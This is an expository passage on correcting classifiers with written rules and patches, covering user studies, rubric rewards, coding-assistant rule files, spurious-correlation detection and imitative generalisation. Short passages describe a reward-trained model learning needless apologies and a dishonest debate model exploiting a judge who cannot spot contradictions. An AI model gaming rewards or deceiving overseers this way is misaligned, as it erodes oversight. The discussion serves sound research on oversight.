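A language model takes the rule and the review together as input, so it can apply a rule such as "if a review calls the watch unpredictable, then it is negative", which a program that only looks for words can't do. The expert no longer has to express her conditions as words to search for, thresholds or other features that a program can compute.

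The drawback is that the text of the rule no longer fixes its coverage. Anyone can work out which reviews contain a given word, and the answer will be the same next year. It is less clear whether "Battery life is unpredictable" or "Unpredictable clasp, awful strap" calls the watch itself unpredictable. One language model might apply the rule to reviews 1, 2 and 3, and another only to review 1. For a clause s, a dataset D and a language model M, the coverage becomes

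cov(s, D, M) = { (x, y) in D : M judges that x satisfies s }

A company that replaces M with a newer model can therefore change the rule's coverage and precision without editing a word of it.

### Natural-language patches

In 2022, language models did not reliably follow a correction placed in front of a text. Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, therefore trained a classifier to use such corrections, which they called patches. A patch has the form "if c, then q". One part of the system, the gate, estimates the probability g(x, c) that the condition c is true of the text x. Another part, the interpreter, makes a new prediction I(x, q) from the text and the consequence q. The system then combines this with the base classifier's prediction f(x):

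Fix(x) = g(x, c) · I(x, q) + [1 − g(x, c)] · f(x)

Some patches name a class, as in "if service is bad, then label is negative", and the interpreter returns that class. Others supply a fact, as in "if food is described as bomb, then food is good", which the interpreter must combine with the rest of the review.

The formula resembles Nikitin and Kaski's weighted average, but the weight varies from case to case. Suppose the base classifier gives a review a probability of 0.90 of being positive, and a patch specifies the negative class. If the gate returns 0.95, the probability falls to 0.05 · 0.90 = 0.045, and the patch overrides the classifier. If the gate returns 0.02, the probability falls only to 0.88. If there are several patches, the system uses only the one with the highest gate value.

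Murty and colleagues first trained the classifier on film reviews, then used artificial sentences built from templates to teach it to apply patches. A model could learn from such sentences that "greasy" is bad and ignore the patch. To prevent this, they used invented words such as "wug", which meant "good" in one example and "bad" in another, so that only the patch gave the meaning. A developer could then add or remove patches without further training.

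The researchers wrote between one and seven patches for each of several tests. The table gives accuracy in percent, except in the last row, which gives F1 for the separate task of deciding whether two people in a sentence are married.

| Test | Base classifier | Regular expressions | Patch placed before the text | Gate and interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews that mention stars | 93.1 | 92.7 | 90.8 | 94.5 |
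| Yelp reviews with slang such as "bomb" | 89.1 | 91.9 | 85.2 | 93.2 |
| The same slang words in their ordinary sense | 100 | 88.1 | 70.1 | 100 |
| Clothing reviews | 89.6 | 90.0 | 88.3 | 90.1 |
| Married couples | 65.5 | 61.0 | 65.7 | 72.9 |

The gains on reviews were small, but they came on restaurant and clothing reviews after training on film reviews. The third row shows the advantage over keyword rules most clearly. A regular expression that counts "bomb" as praise would also do so in a sentence about police finding a bomb in the restaurant.

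The marriage test shows how uncertain coverage can be. Using all seven patches together raised F1 from 65.5 to 72.9, but six of them lowered it when used alone, in one case to 49.4. Murty and colleagues write that each patch lowered performance when used alone, although in their table the patch about having a son together raised F1 slightly, to 66.8.

The gate often returned values that were too high. Suppose the base classifier gives marriage a probability of 0.8 for the sentence "Anna and Ben have a son". The patch "if Ben is the son of Anna, then negative" doesn't apply, but the gate might still return 0.7, which lowers the probability to 0.24. If the system also has the patch "if Anna and Ben have a son, then positive", with a gate value of 0.9, it uses that patch instead because its gate value is higher, and the probability becomes 0.98. The order of the gate values was often right even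 when the values were wrong, so a patch that applied often kept the system from using one that didn't.

Murty and colleagues also checked by hand whether the chosen patch's condition was true in cases where the patch had changed the prediction. It was true in only 42.9% of these cases, and in 72.3% of those where the new prediction was correct.

The base classifier needed over 100 labelled examples to match the patches on the star reviews and the married couples. On the slang reviews, 16 examples were enough, but the classifier then did considerably worse on ordinary uses of the same words. These figures don't include the work of finding errors. Murty and colleagues read 10 to 20 errors before writing patches for a set of reviews. The classifier was 93.6% accurate on the star reviews after the extra training, and at that accuracy someone would have to check about 160 to 310 reviews to find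 that many errors. Patches save this effort only if the errors are found another way, such as through complaints.

### A written policy and two revisions

General-purpose language models have since become much better at following instructions. A developer can now write a policy that defines the classes, with their conditions and exceptions, and have a model apply it to each case. There is often no separate base classifier, and changes to the policy take effect with the next case.

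In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that take a written policy and a text and return a class with the reasoning behind it. OpenAI tested them with several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the classes were right under all of them. This measure is strict, because a model that is right 90% of the time on each of five policies would get all five right for only 59% of texts if its errors were independent. According to OpenAI, the new models did better on this test than its general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking, but a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform them. The test was OpenAI's own, so it doesn't show how well the models apply a policy that an outsider wrote for an unfamiliar subject.

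Suppose the watch company gives a language model this policy: "A review is negative if it reports a fault in the watch. Otherwise it is positive." If the model reads it as intended, it classifies all eleven watch reviews correctly, including "Stopped after a week", which no keyword rule had covered. Then review 12 arrives from a customer who is delighted because the company replaced a faulty watch the same day. The policy makes it negative, so the expert revises the policy twice:

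- Policy 2 adds "unless the company repaired or replaced the watch".
- Policy 3 changes the exception to "unless a repair or replacement solved the problem".

| No. | Review | True class | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The first one stopped after a week. They replaced it the same day, and I'm delighted. | positive | negative | positive | positive |
| 13 | They've replaced it twice and it still runs slow. | negative | negative | positive | negative |
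| 14 | It kept stopping. Repaired at last, after four months of unanswered emails. Never again. | negative | negative | positive | positive |

Policy 2 corrects the error on review 12 but misclassifies reviews 13 and 14, which policy 1 got right. The expert notices the error on review 13 and writes policy 3, which corrects it. Review 14 is still misclassified, because the repair did solve the problem and the customer is angry about the wait.

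Policies 1 and 3 each classify two of these three reviews correctly, so two rounds of revision only replaced one error with another. Whether policy 3 is better depends on whether the company receives more reviews like 12 or like 14. The test for overrides also applies to revisions. Policy 2 changed three predictions, and only one of the changes was correct, so q was 1/3 and the revision did harm, although it fixed the error that prompted it.

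The expert could have caught this by running policy 2 on a stored set of reviews with known classes. When she adds a condition to a keyword rule, she can work out from the text which predictions it might change. But rewording one sentence of a policy for a language model may also affect how the model applies the others, so it is safer to rerun the whole set after every revision.

### Labels, keyword rules and prompts compared

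People who write a policy still have to put their preferences into words, which takes effort that labelling doesn't. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, compared the two approaches, and keyword rules as well, with 37 people who had no programming experience. The participants imagined that their videos about gun control had gone viral and that they wanted a filter for unwelcome comments. Each first sorted 100 real YouTube comments into "keep" and "remove", which gave the researchers a personal test set. They then had 15 minutes with each of three systems, in random order:

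- In the label system, they labelled comments that the program was unsure about, and a simple classifier learned from the labels.
- In the rule system, they listed words and phrases, with exceptions if they wished. The program could suggest similar words.
- In the prompt system, they described in plain language what to remove and could add examples. A 2023 version of GPT-4 applied each description.

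The differences between the finished filters, in percentage points, were:

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts compared with rules | +0.1 | −2.3 | +23.2 | +10.5 |
| Prompts compared with labels | −0.3 | +7.4 | +20.5 | +14.1 |
| Rules compared with labels | −0.4 | +9.7 | −2.7 | +3.6 |

The higher recall and F1 of prompts were statistically significant, but all three systems had the same accuracy. On average, people wanted to remove about 35 of their 100 comments, so with recall 23 points higher, prompts caught roughly eight more of these than keyword rules did. For accuracy to stay the same, prompts must also have removed about eight more comments that people wanted to keep. Someone who would rather see a few insults than lose a friendly comment might choose the keyword rules.

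Participants who wrote prompts reached, on average, 95% of their best F1 within five minutes, but then made little progress. Precision stalled or fell slightly with both prompts and rules. Wang and colleagues observed that people tended to add new kinds of unwanted comment and seldom narrowed their existing descriptions, because narrowing took more thought. Adding a new kind can raise recall, but it doesn't restore comments that were removed by mistake.

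Participants who did try to narrow a description often failed. One couldn't get the model to separate mild insults from harmful attacks, and another couldn't get it to separate threats from harmless uses of "shoot" or "kill". A filter for harmful descriptions removed the comment "Jessica is the best", and the participant who wrote the filter couldn't work out why. One participant pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt as an example, and the filter still let it through.

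Some people responded by using the older methods inside the prompt system. They wrote lists of words, as in a keyword rule, or added misclassified comments as examples, which amounts to labelling. A word list in a prompt can still catch misspellings, but the model may also remove comments that express similar ideas in other words.

When participants ranked the three systems for use in real life, no system ranked significantly higher than the others. They found labelling less demanding than the other two and preferred it when they could recognise an unwelcome comment only when they saw it. They preferred keyword rules for avoiding a specific subject, such as news of a bombing that had affected them personally. Prompts suited preferences that were clear but general.

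The experiment didn't test a distribution shift, because all the comments came from the same three videos. It also used an old language model, and a newer one might distinguish threats from figures of speech more reliably. The participants' habit of adding descriptions without changing the old ones depends less on the model, so it may well persist with a newer one.

### Revising without the right answers

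The participants in that study sorted 100 comments before they wrote a prompt. Many people skip this step and just write instructions, look at some of the model's labels, revise the instructions and stop when the results seem good. In *Prompting in the Dark*, He, Naphade and Huang (2025) tested whether this approach works.

The study's 20 participants, nearly all graduate students, used a spreadsheet tool to write rules for grading tweets about Covid on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. GPT-4o applied the rules to a sample of tweets. The participants looked at the grades, revised the rules and ran them on another sample, at least four times in all. Each person graded 50 tweets by hand only at the end, and the researchers used these grades to evaluate every earlier version of that person's rules.

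Average accuracy rose from 54.2% with the first version to 55.3% after four revisions. Accuracy rose for nine people, fell for ten and stayed the same for one. The average squared error, which also reflects how far off each grade is, rose from 0.78 to 0.81. With 50 tweets per person, each tweet accounts for two percentage points, so the average gain was about half a tweet per person. A single person's rise or fall may be chance, but the group clearly made no reliable progress.

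The participants, however, believed the tool had helped them improve their prompts, giving it an average rating of 6.4 on a scale from 1 to 7.

He and colleagues also varied what people saw. Accuracy had improved by the end for six of the ten people who received 50 tweets per round, compared with three of the ten who received only 10. It improved for seven of the 12 who didn't see the model's explanations, but for only two of the eight who did. These comparisons are weaker than they look, because in both cases the group that improved had started lower:

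| Group | First version | End of session |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tweets per round | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| 10 tweets per round | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| No explanations | 51.0% | 53.5% |
| Explanations | 59.0% | 56.3% |

If some of the high starting scores were due to luck, the high scores would tend to fall and the low ones to rise, regardless of what people saw in between.

The explanations may also have influenced the people who read them. In the final hand grading, average agreement between participants, corrected for chance, was 0.33 among those who saw explanations and 0.19 among the rest. He and colleagues suspect that the participants who saw explanations moved towards the model's view when they were supposed to be teaching it their own. If so, the model influenced the final grades, and they are not an independent test of the rules.

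He and colleagues tried four methods for rewriting prompts automatically, from a toolkit called DSPy, on the examples that people had approved along the way, about 11 per person by the end. None improved accuracy consistently, probably because there were too few examples. The researchers recommend that people label 50 to 100 cases by hand before they start, and that the tool use these to display a score. Wu and colleagues found with film reviews that experts can overfit a visible score on 100 cases, so a second labelled set that the expert doesn't see would also be useful.

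### Criteria that change as people grade

Labelling cases in advance assumes the expert already knows what she wants. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes a tool called EvalGen and a study with nine practitioners who had built products with language models. They wanted automatic checks on a model's output, which in the study was a list of the people and organisations named in a tweet, with a sentence about each. EvalGen suggests criteria, which the user can edit, and writes several candidate checks for each criterion, some in code and some as instructions for a language model. The user marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the check that best matches her marks.

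As participants graded more outputs, they added criteria and redefined existing ones, which the researchers call criteria drift. Several also changed earlier grades. Two participants graded some outputs before choosing any criteria, and one of them found rules this way that weren't in the original instructions. Another participant, who had chosen criteria first, thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before starting.

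Criteria drift looks like concept shift in the data, because the same output now has a different right class. But the change is in the expert's view, not in the world, and it makes her old grades misleading. Suppose an employee of the watch company grades 40 draft replies to customers. She accepts all of the first 20, including eight that leave out the return address. She then decides that the address matters, so she rejects the eight of the next 20 that leave it out and accepts the other 12.

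| Candidate check | Agrees with her original grades | Agrees after she regrades the first 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Reject replies without the address | 32 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Accept every reply | 32 of 40 | 24 of 40 |

When a program counts agreements with the original grades, the check she wants scores about the same as no check at all. If she regrades the first 20 replies, the right check scores much higher. A company that tests its revisions on stored labelled cases has the same problem, so it needs to review the labels whenever the policy changes.

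Grading every output against every criterion at once was also difficult, and three participants wanted to grade one criterion at a time. When asked whether the finished checks agreed with their grades, the nine participants gave scores from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with an average of 3.8.

A separate test compared EvalGen with SPADE, a system that chooses criteria without human help. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad ones and SPADE's nine caught 49%. Both wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones. One of SPADE's checks looked for phrases such as "never order", while EvalGen had a language model check whether the description was entirely positive. On summaries of medical calls, the two systems did equally well. The researchers chose EvalGen's criteria themselves, and two of them had also graded all the outputs, so they knew better than most users what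 to ask for.

### Written rules as rewards

Developers also use written criteria to train language models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI broke down the behaviour they wanted into simple statements about an answer, such as whether it contains an apology or a judgmental remark. A language model estimates how far each statement is true, and the total reward is

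R = R_help + Σᵢ wᵢ · φᵢ

R_help is an existing score for helpfulness, φᵢ is the language model's estimate for statement i, and wᵢ is a weight that a program fits to examples of better and worse answers. In experiments, the method reached an F1 of 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback. A rubric similarly lists criteria, often written for one question, with points for each, and a language model adds up the points an answer earns.

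A loosely written criterion causes more trouble here than in a classifier, because training pushes the model towards any answer that scores well. Suppose the watch company trains a model to answer reviews, with two points for an apology and one for the return address. The model may learn to apologise to the customer who wrote that the watch "keeps perfect time". The company then revises the first criterion to "apologises if the customer reports a fault, and not otherwise". This removes the reward for needless apologies, but the score now depends on what the grading model classifies as a fault, and the customer who waited four months for a repair may get no apology for the wait. The company must also retrain the model before the revision takes effect, whereas a revised policy applies to the next case.

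### Rule files for coding assistants

Software developers now revise plain-language rules as part of their daily work. Code editors with a built-in language model, such as Cursor, read a file of standing instructions, for example "Use UPPER_SNAKE_CASE for constants". In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 99 developers and collected 7,310 such rules from 83 open-source projects whose developers said they used these editors.

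Developers changed their rules often, mostly by adding to them. The researchers found 1,540 substantial changes and could identify a reason for 504. Only 32 of these, about 6%, were made to correct the assistant's mistakes. More often, developers extended the rules to new parts of a project or supplied background information. Yet 78% of surveyed developers named correcting mistakes as a main reason for changing their rules.

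Cai and colleagues attribute the gap to frustration, which makes people remember fixing errors better than making routine updates. The study's methods may also explain part of the gap. The researchers kept a change only if the commit message or the other files in the same commit (a saved set of changes) clearly showed the reason for it. That reason is easy to see when a rule about a new folder is committed with the folder, but it may not be recorded when a developer adds a rule out of annoyance at a bad suggestion. The survey also counted people rather than updates, so a developer who had corrected one mistake in 50 updates could still select correcting mistakes as a reason.

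When developers corrected a mistake, they added a new rule in 22 of the 32 cases and edited an existing one in only seven. Wang and colleagues found that people who wrote comment filters also tended to add rules rather than edit them. Adding rules saves effort at first, but the file grows longer and its rules may begin to contradict each other. Developers did remove some rules. They rarely changed rules about security and performance, but more than 60% of those changes were deletions.

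Cai and colleagues tested whether compliance with a rule rises after the rule is added or modified. They selected 160 such rules, and a language model checked up to five commits before each change and up to five after it. Average compliance rose from 49.1% before the change to 72.1% afterwards. It was highest, at 76.0%, in the commit that changed the rule, and fell to about 65% by the fourth and fifth commits after it.

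| Type of rule | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and versions of software libraries | 33.3% | 98.2% |
| Code style | 70.0% | 77.2% |
| System architecture | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| Project documentation | 33.8% | 40.0% |

Cai and colleagues don't claim that the new rules caused the rise. A developer may have changed the code by hand in the same commit as the rules. Many rule changes record a decision the team has just made. If a project switches to another library and adds a rule about it, the old code will break the rule and the new code will follow it, even if the assistant never reads the file. The very large rise for libraries fits this explanation.

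The sample also leaves out the rules that depend most on a language model's judgement. The researchers kept only rules that a simple script could check, such as file names and exact keywords, so that they could measure compliance objectively. For such rules, a team could run the script instead of relying on the assistant to follow them. In the survey, 18 of the 99 developers reported that the assistant often ignored their rules or that the rules had unwanted side effects. A direct test would give the same assistant the same tasks with the old and the new file, so that only the wording of the rules differed.

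## What limits rule feedback as oversight

Rule feedback lets people oversee a model only if they can notice an error, know why it is an error, state the reason in terms the program can use, and check what their rule does to other cases. Most of the experiments so far made at least one of these easier than it would be in practice. For example, the ten people in Nikitin and Kaski's four-cluster study only had to correct cases that the researchers had already identified as errors.

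### Noticing the error

When people review only a sample of the predictions, an error can go unnoticed for months. Suppose the watch company classifies 10,000 reviews a week, and an employee reads a random 1% of them. If the classifier makes one particular kind of mistake ten times a week, the chance that her sample contains at least one example is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

She may also read the example and not notice the error. In Lee and Teo's study, people who were shown a table of warnings still accepted 38% of the wrong predictions. If she misses errors at the same rate, her chance of catching this error falls to about 6% a week, and it will last nearly four months on average. She could instead read the cases where the classifier is least certain, but then she would miss its confident errors.

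A person can also look for bad reasons behind predictions that are still correct. For example, a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays might rely on a hospital's tag in the image. The tag is a spurious signal because it predicts the class in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. As long as the tag correlates with the disease, the predictions are correct and reviewing them won't reveal the problem, but the model may fail at another hospital.

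In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations of a model's predictions reveal such signals. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To check whether a model relied on the signal, they added it to images that the model had placed in other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the signal's class. They called a model spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal.

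One kind of explanation is a heat map of the pixels that influenced a prediction. When an image contained a tag, heat maps from the spurious models highlighted it, but so did heat maps from normal models that ignored the tag. Adebayo and colleagues scored how closely each map matched an ideal one that highlights only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. On photographs of dogs, the simplest heat-map method gave an average score of 0.71 for the spurious model and 0.76 for the normal one. Someone looking at these maps would have had at least as much reason to suspect the normal model as the spurious one.

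The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to judge classifiers of dog breeds. They told one group about possible spurious signals and left the other group uninformed. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Spurious model, uninformed | Spurious model, informed |
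|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Concept scores measure how much a class depends on a named concept, such as stripes. Only the informed people who saw these scores rejected the spurious model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations works for people who don't know what to look for. Heat maps and concept scores did lower uninformed people's median rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3, which is slightly more encouraging. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and someone who is undecided about a model doesn't yet have anything to write a rule about.

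*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion. It presents a way to measure how well any type of explanation detects a spurious signal that nobody knows about in advance, and its subtitle claims that some explanations may be effective. The two papers may be less opposed than they seem, because in the tests by Adebayo and colleagues, most heat maps from spurious and normal models differed considerably even on images without the tag. An explanation can thus contain evidence of a problem and a person can still miss it, especially if she has no normal model for comparison.

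Newer methods try to tell the person which concepts a classifier may be wrongly relying on. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, extract the audio segments that explain a classifier's decisions. Audio-language models caption the segments, and a language model lists the concepts that recur. On datasets with controlled spurious correlations, the method reliably found the ones the classifier had learned, such as using laughter to predict applause.

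In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes patterns that are common but not logically necessary for the task. Each pattern has a description and a short test that returns true or false for any text. The test is in effect a clause of a rule, so anyone can compute its coverage. Another language model later edits texts to help check whether the classifier depends on the pattern.

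A program can also change an image until the prediction flips. If it changes the mouth to turn "not smiling" into "smiling", the classifier is probably relying on a relevant feature, but if it changes the background, the classifier may be relying on an irrelevant one. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends changing one concept at a time and producing several different versions, so that together they reveal everything the classifier relies on. The robot study by Peng and colleagues suggests that such edited examples help people find the cause of a failure.

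These methods let people judge a named problem instead of searching for an unknown one, which is also when concept scores worked. Judging the problem still takes knowledge of the subject. Laughter is reasonable evidence of applause at a comedy show but not at a graduation, and the list of concepts doesn't show where the company will use the classifier. A method can also list only what its language model can describe, so it may leave out a signal that has no ordinary name.

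### Knowing the reason and putting it into words

Once the expert has noticed an error, she has to explain it, but people's explanations of their own judgements are often wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described a test in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave the position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often report a plausible reason for a choice because they can't observe how they made it.

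An expert who corrects a classifier may misunderstand how she makes her own judgments. Suppose she recognises complaints about watches mostly by their tone but believes she is checking whether they mention a fault. Nearly all her labels could be correct, but her rule would miss every angry review that mentions no fault. Labelling reviews would let her pass on what she knows without having to understand it.

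However, a rule only has to be right about the cases it covers, even if it doesn't describe how the expert reached her judgement. This is the idea behind ripple-down rules. The stockings test is also an extreme case, because the shoppers had no good reason to prefer any pair. By contrast, a lender who refuses a 19-year-old under a written age limit knows the reason for the refusal.

In the study of tweets by He and colleagues, GPT-4o applied people's final rules, and the results matched only about 55% of those people's own grades. People may not have fully known their own criteria, but GPT-4o may also have misread the rules, and people may have graded inconsistently. To separate these causes, researchers could have other people apply the rules and ask the participants to grade some tweets twice. If two people applying a rule agree with each other but not with the person who wrote it, the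 rule probably leaves something out.

Even an expert who knows her reason may not be able to state it in the terms available for writing rules, as with the student whose reason for filing an email depended on who the company's chairman was. Language models have removed much of this limit for text, but not for knowledge that people have never put into words, such as how a therapist recognises that a patient is leaning to compensate for a weak arm.

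### Checking the rule on other cases

A plausible rule can be wrong on the target, and unlabelled data can't show which it is. Suppose a lender's classifier predicts who will repay, and an expert adds the rule "if an applicant has changed jobs twice this year, then refuse". Frequent changes may be a sign of unstable work. In a new labour market, they may instead be how people get higher pay. In both situations below, the lender receives exactly the same applications:

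| Situation | Predictions overridden | Overrides that are right | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job changes mean unstable work | 5% | 90% | +4 points |
| Job changes mean higher pay | 5% | 30% | −2 points |

The expert's confidence can't replace labels, because she could argue convincingly for either explanation. Labelling a small random sample of overrides would settle the question, as it would for the watch reviews. For loans, though, labels take years to arrive, and the lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. To test the rule, the lender would have to approve some applicants the rule rejects. When the labels are the expert's own opinions, her criteria may also change as she grades.

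Without such a test, people may rely on their impression of whether the model has improved, which can be wrong. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) describes an experiment with a simulated system that detected objects in images. Giving feedback lowered people's trust in the system and their estimates of its accuracy, whether or not the accuracy had improved.

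The same researchers later ran a larger series of experiments, reported in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026). The system was right 80% of the time in every round and never learned anything. But some participants believed it was updating from their feedback, because the researchers told them so and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds.

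In the first experiment, the system drew boxes around faces in photographs. All participants marked each result as right or wrong, and half also corrected the boxes. In the other two experiments, a classifier decided whether passages came from a history or a computer science textbook and displayed the five words that had influenced it most. One group gave no feedback that would supposedly change the system, another corrected the classifications and rated the words, and a third also rewrote the list.

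| Experiment | Participants | Estimated accuracy from first to last round | Effect of the kind of feedback on the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 107 online workers | fell | not significant |
| Textbooks, fixed order | 144 online workers | rose | not significant |
| Textbooks, varied order | 94 students | rose | not significant |

According to the abstract, feedback on the faces lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but the results don't support this. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the one in estimated accuracy came close. People who corrected boxes did think the system had changed more for the worse. The data for two of the four groups came from the 2020 experiment, so this was not an independent attempt to repeat it.

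The textbook experiments are closer to rule feedback, because people specified which words the classifier should count. The researchers also trained it on only the first 70% of each textbook, so the later chapters of the history book contained periods and words that weren't in the training data. Participants who rewrote the word lists thought the classifier was improving, although their changes had no effect on it. Participants who had no reason to expect any change also thought it was improving, so the feedback itself probably didn't cause the illusion. People may have become used to the classifier's reasoning.

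Honeycutt and colleagues think the results differ because a face is either in a box or not, whereas people can disagree about which words matter most. They acknowledge that they didn't test this directly. Another difference is that the textbook task showed reasons for each prediction. Whatever the cause, the impressions were wrong in both directions, so an expert who feels that her rules are working, or that they have made things worse, still has to measure their effect.

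### Imitative generalisation

Labels can't provide that measurement when nobody can judge the target cases. A model might learn facts from billions of examples and then answer questions that its overseers can't check. The overseers can train it on questions they can answer, but a model that gives the best answer it can on every question would do no better on those than a model that gives the answer people would find convincing. The two models would differ only on the questions that nobody can check.

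Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed an approach to this problem in *Learning the prior* (2020). His colleague Beth Barnes explained a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (2021). Both posts describe an unfinished research proposal in which a program searches for a hypothesis that people find plausible and that explains the labelled source data. People then use this hypothesis to label target cases.

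The hypothesis, Z, could be a few pages of text about how to classify the cases. For source inputs x with known classes y, its score is

score(Z) = log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

Prior(Z) is how plausible people find Z before seeing the data. P(y | x, Z) is the probability that a person would give to the right class of x if she took Z as true. The procedure has four steps:

1. People judge the plausibility of various hypotheses and classify source cases on the assumption that a given hypothesis is true. Neural networks learn to imitate both kinds of judgement.
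2. A program uses these networks to search for the hypothesis with the highest score, Z*. As the search reaches new hypotheses, people judge some of them and the networks learn from these judgements too.
3. People read Z* and use it to label a random sample of target cases.
4. Another network learns from these labels and classifies the remaining target cases.

Barnes gives the example of a classifier that recognises dog breeds. Every husky in the source photographs stands on snow, but some huskies in the target photographs stand on grass. An ordinary network may learn that white pixels in the lower half of the image mean "husky". People would find this rule much less plausible than "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf", even if they had never heard of huskies.

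Some invented numbers show how the score uses this preference. Suppose there are 100 source photographs, and people who take either hypothesis as true give the right class a probability of 0.90 each time. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Log prior | Fit to 100 photographs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluffy, wolf-like dog | 0.01 | −4.6 | −10.5 | −15.1 |
| White pixels in the lower half | 0.00001 | −11.5 | −10.5 | −22.0 |

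The photographs fit both hypotheses equally well, so people rely on their prior and choose the description of the dog. They then use it to label huskies on grass correctly. The same preference would help with the film reviews. "'Unpredictable' is praise" and "'unpredictable' is praise for a plot" may explain the reviews equally well, but people know that the second is more sensible, and it doesn't mislead anyone who later reads about watches.

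The procedure is designed so that no network has to cope with a distribution shift. The network in step 4 learns from a random sample of target cases and classifies other cases from the same distribution. People handle the shift from source to target, guided by Z*. In rule feedback, by contrast, the expert's rule usually covers only part of the target, and the base classifier trained on the source still decides the rest.

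The proposal would also relieve the expert of some of the four demands. The program searches the labelled data for errors and the reasons for them, so she doesn't have to notice every problem or work out its cause. But she must be able to understand the hypothesis, and her sense of what is plausible replaces target labels as a check. Barnes notes that nobody would need the proposal for dogs, since a company could give its labellers a guide to the breeds. It is meant for subjects that have no guide and too much data for people to write one.

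### Objections and later work

A plausible hypothesis can score lower than an implausible one that fits only slightly better. Snow is easier to recognise than a resemblance to a wolf, so people who took the white-pixel hypothesis as true might give the right class a probability of 0.97 per photograph instead of 0.90. Its fit would improve to −3.0 and its score to −14.6, just above the sensible description's −15.1. With a thousand photographs, the prior would hardly matter. A few source photographs of huskies on grass would correct this, but the source data would then already include the cases that made the shift a problem. The search might also find a hypothesis that is both sensible and precise, which would score higher than both.

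Finding Z* may also be much harder than training an ordinary network, because training adjusts a network's weights in small steps that reduce its error, and there is no similar way to improve a long text. Christiano and Barnes suggest that people could propose and revise hypotheses while a model learns to imitate them, so the search covers only the kinds of hypotheses people would consider. Christiano also admits that a person with a few pages of notes would do worse than one who had spent years practising on the source data.

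Z* would probably have to be far longer to match a network trained on the same data. In the comments on his post, Christiano wrote that he expected it to be about as large as the network's weights, which would make it too long for anyone to read. He originally proposed letting people consult it through other models, for example in a debate where two models argue for different classes and quote short passages from Z* to a human judge. This seems workable for classifying a single case, since someone looking at a fluffy dog doesn't need the entry on greyhounds. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes discussed how the two ideas could support each other.

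It is harder to judge whether the whole of Z* is plausible, as *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains. If the prior is the probability that every statement in Z* is true, a single contradiction reduces it to zero, and rules from several experts often contradict each other. Even without contradictions, 1,000 independent statements that are each 99% likely have a joint probability of about 0.004%, whereas if they all restate the same fact, their joint probability is 99%. A person therefore has to know how the statements depend on each other, but she can consider only a few at a time.

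Comparing them in small groups isn't enough. *Notes on Learning the Prior* makes this point with a four-sided die, and the following sets of claims about one roll show the problem:

| Claims | Probability of each claim | Probability of any two | Probability of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "1 or 4" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "2 or 3" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

A judge who looks only at single claims and pairs of claims can't tell the two sets apart, even though the claims in the second set can't all be true. A dishonest model in a debate could exploit this. The best hope is that a short counterargument always exposes the trick, or that researchers find a way to rule out hypotheses where it works. Nobody has shown either for a hypothesis of realistic size.

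Barnes suggests representing Z as a neural network with notes on what its parts do, instead of as text. The notes might label one unit as a dog-ear detector and another as a husky detector. This could convey far more than words alone. For example, a blind person would need an extremely long text to classify a photograph pixel by pixel, but could classify it easily with reliable detectors for fur, ears and tails.

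The notes have to be true, however, and the network can fit the source photographs even if someone labels its snow detector "husky". Barnes hopes people would find it implausible that a part labeled "husky" responds to white ground and not to ears or fur. But they would have to notice a spurious signal inside a network, and the uninformed participants failed at a similar task when they judged the dog classifiers. Those participants saw heat maps and scores instead of annotated parts, so their failure is a reason for concern but doesn't show that people would miss a false note.

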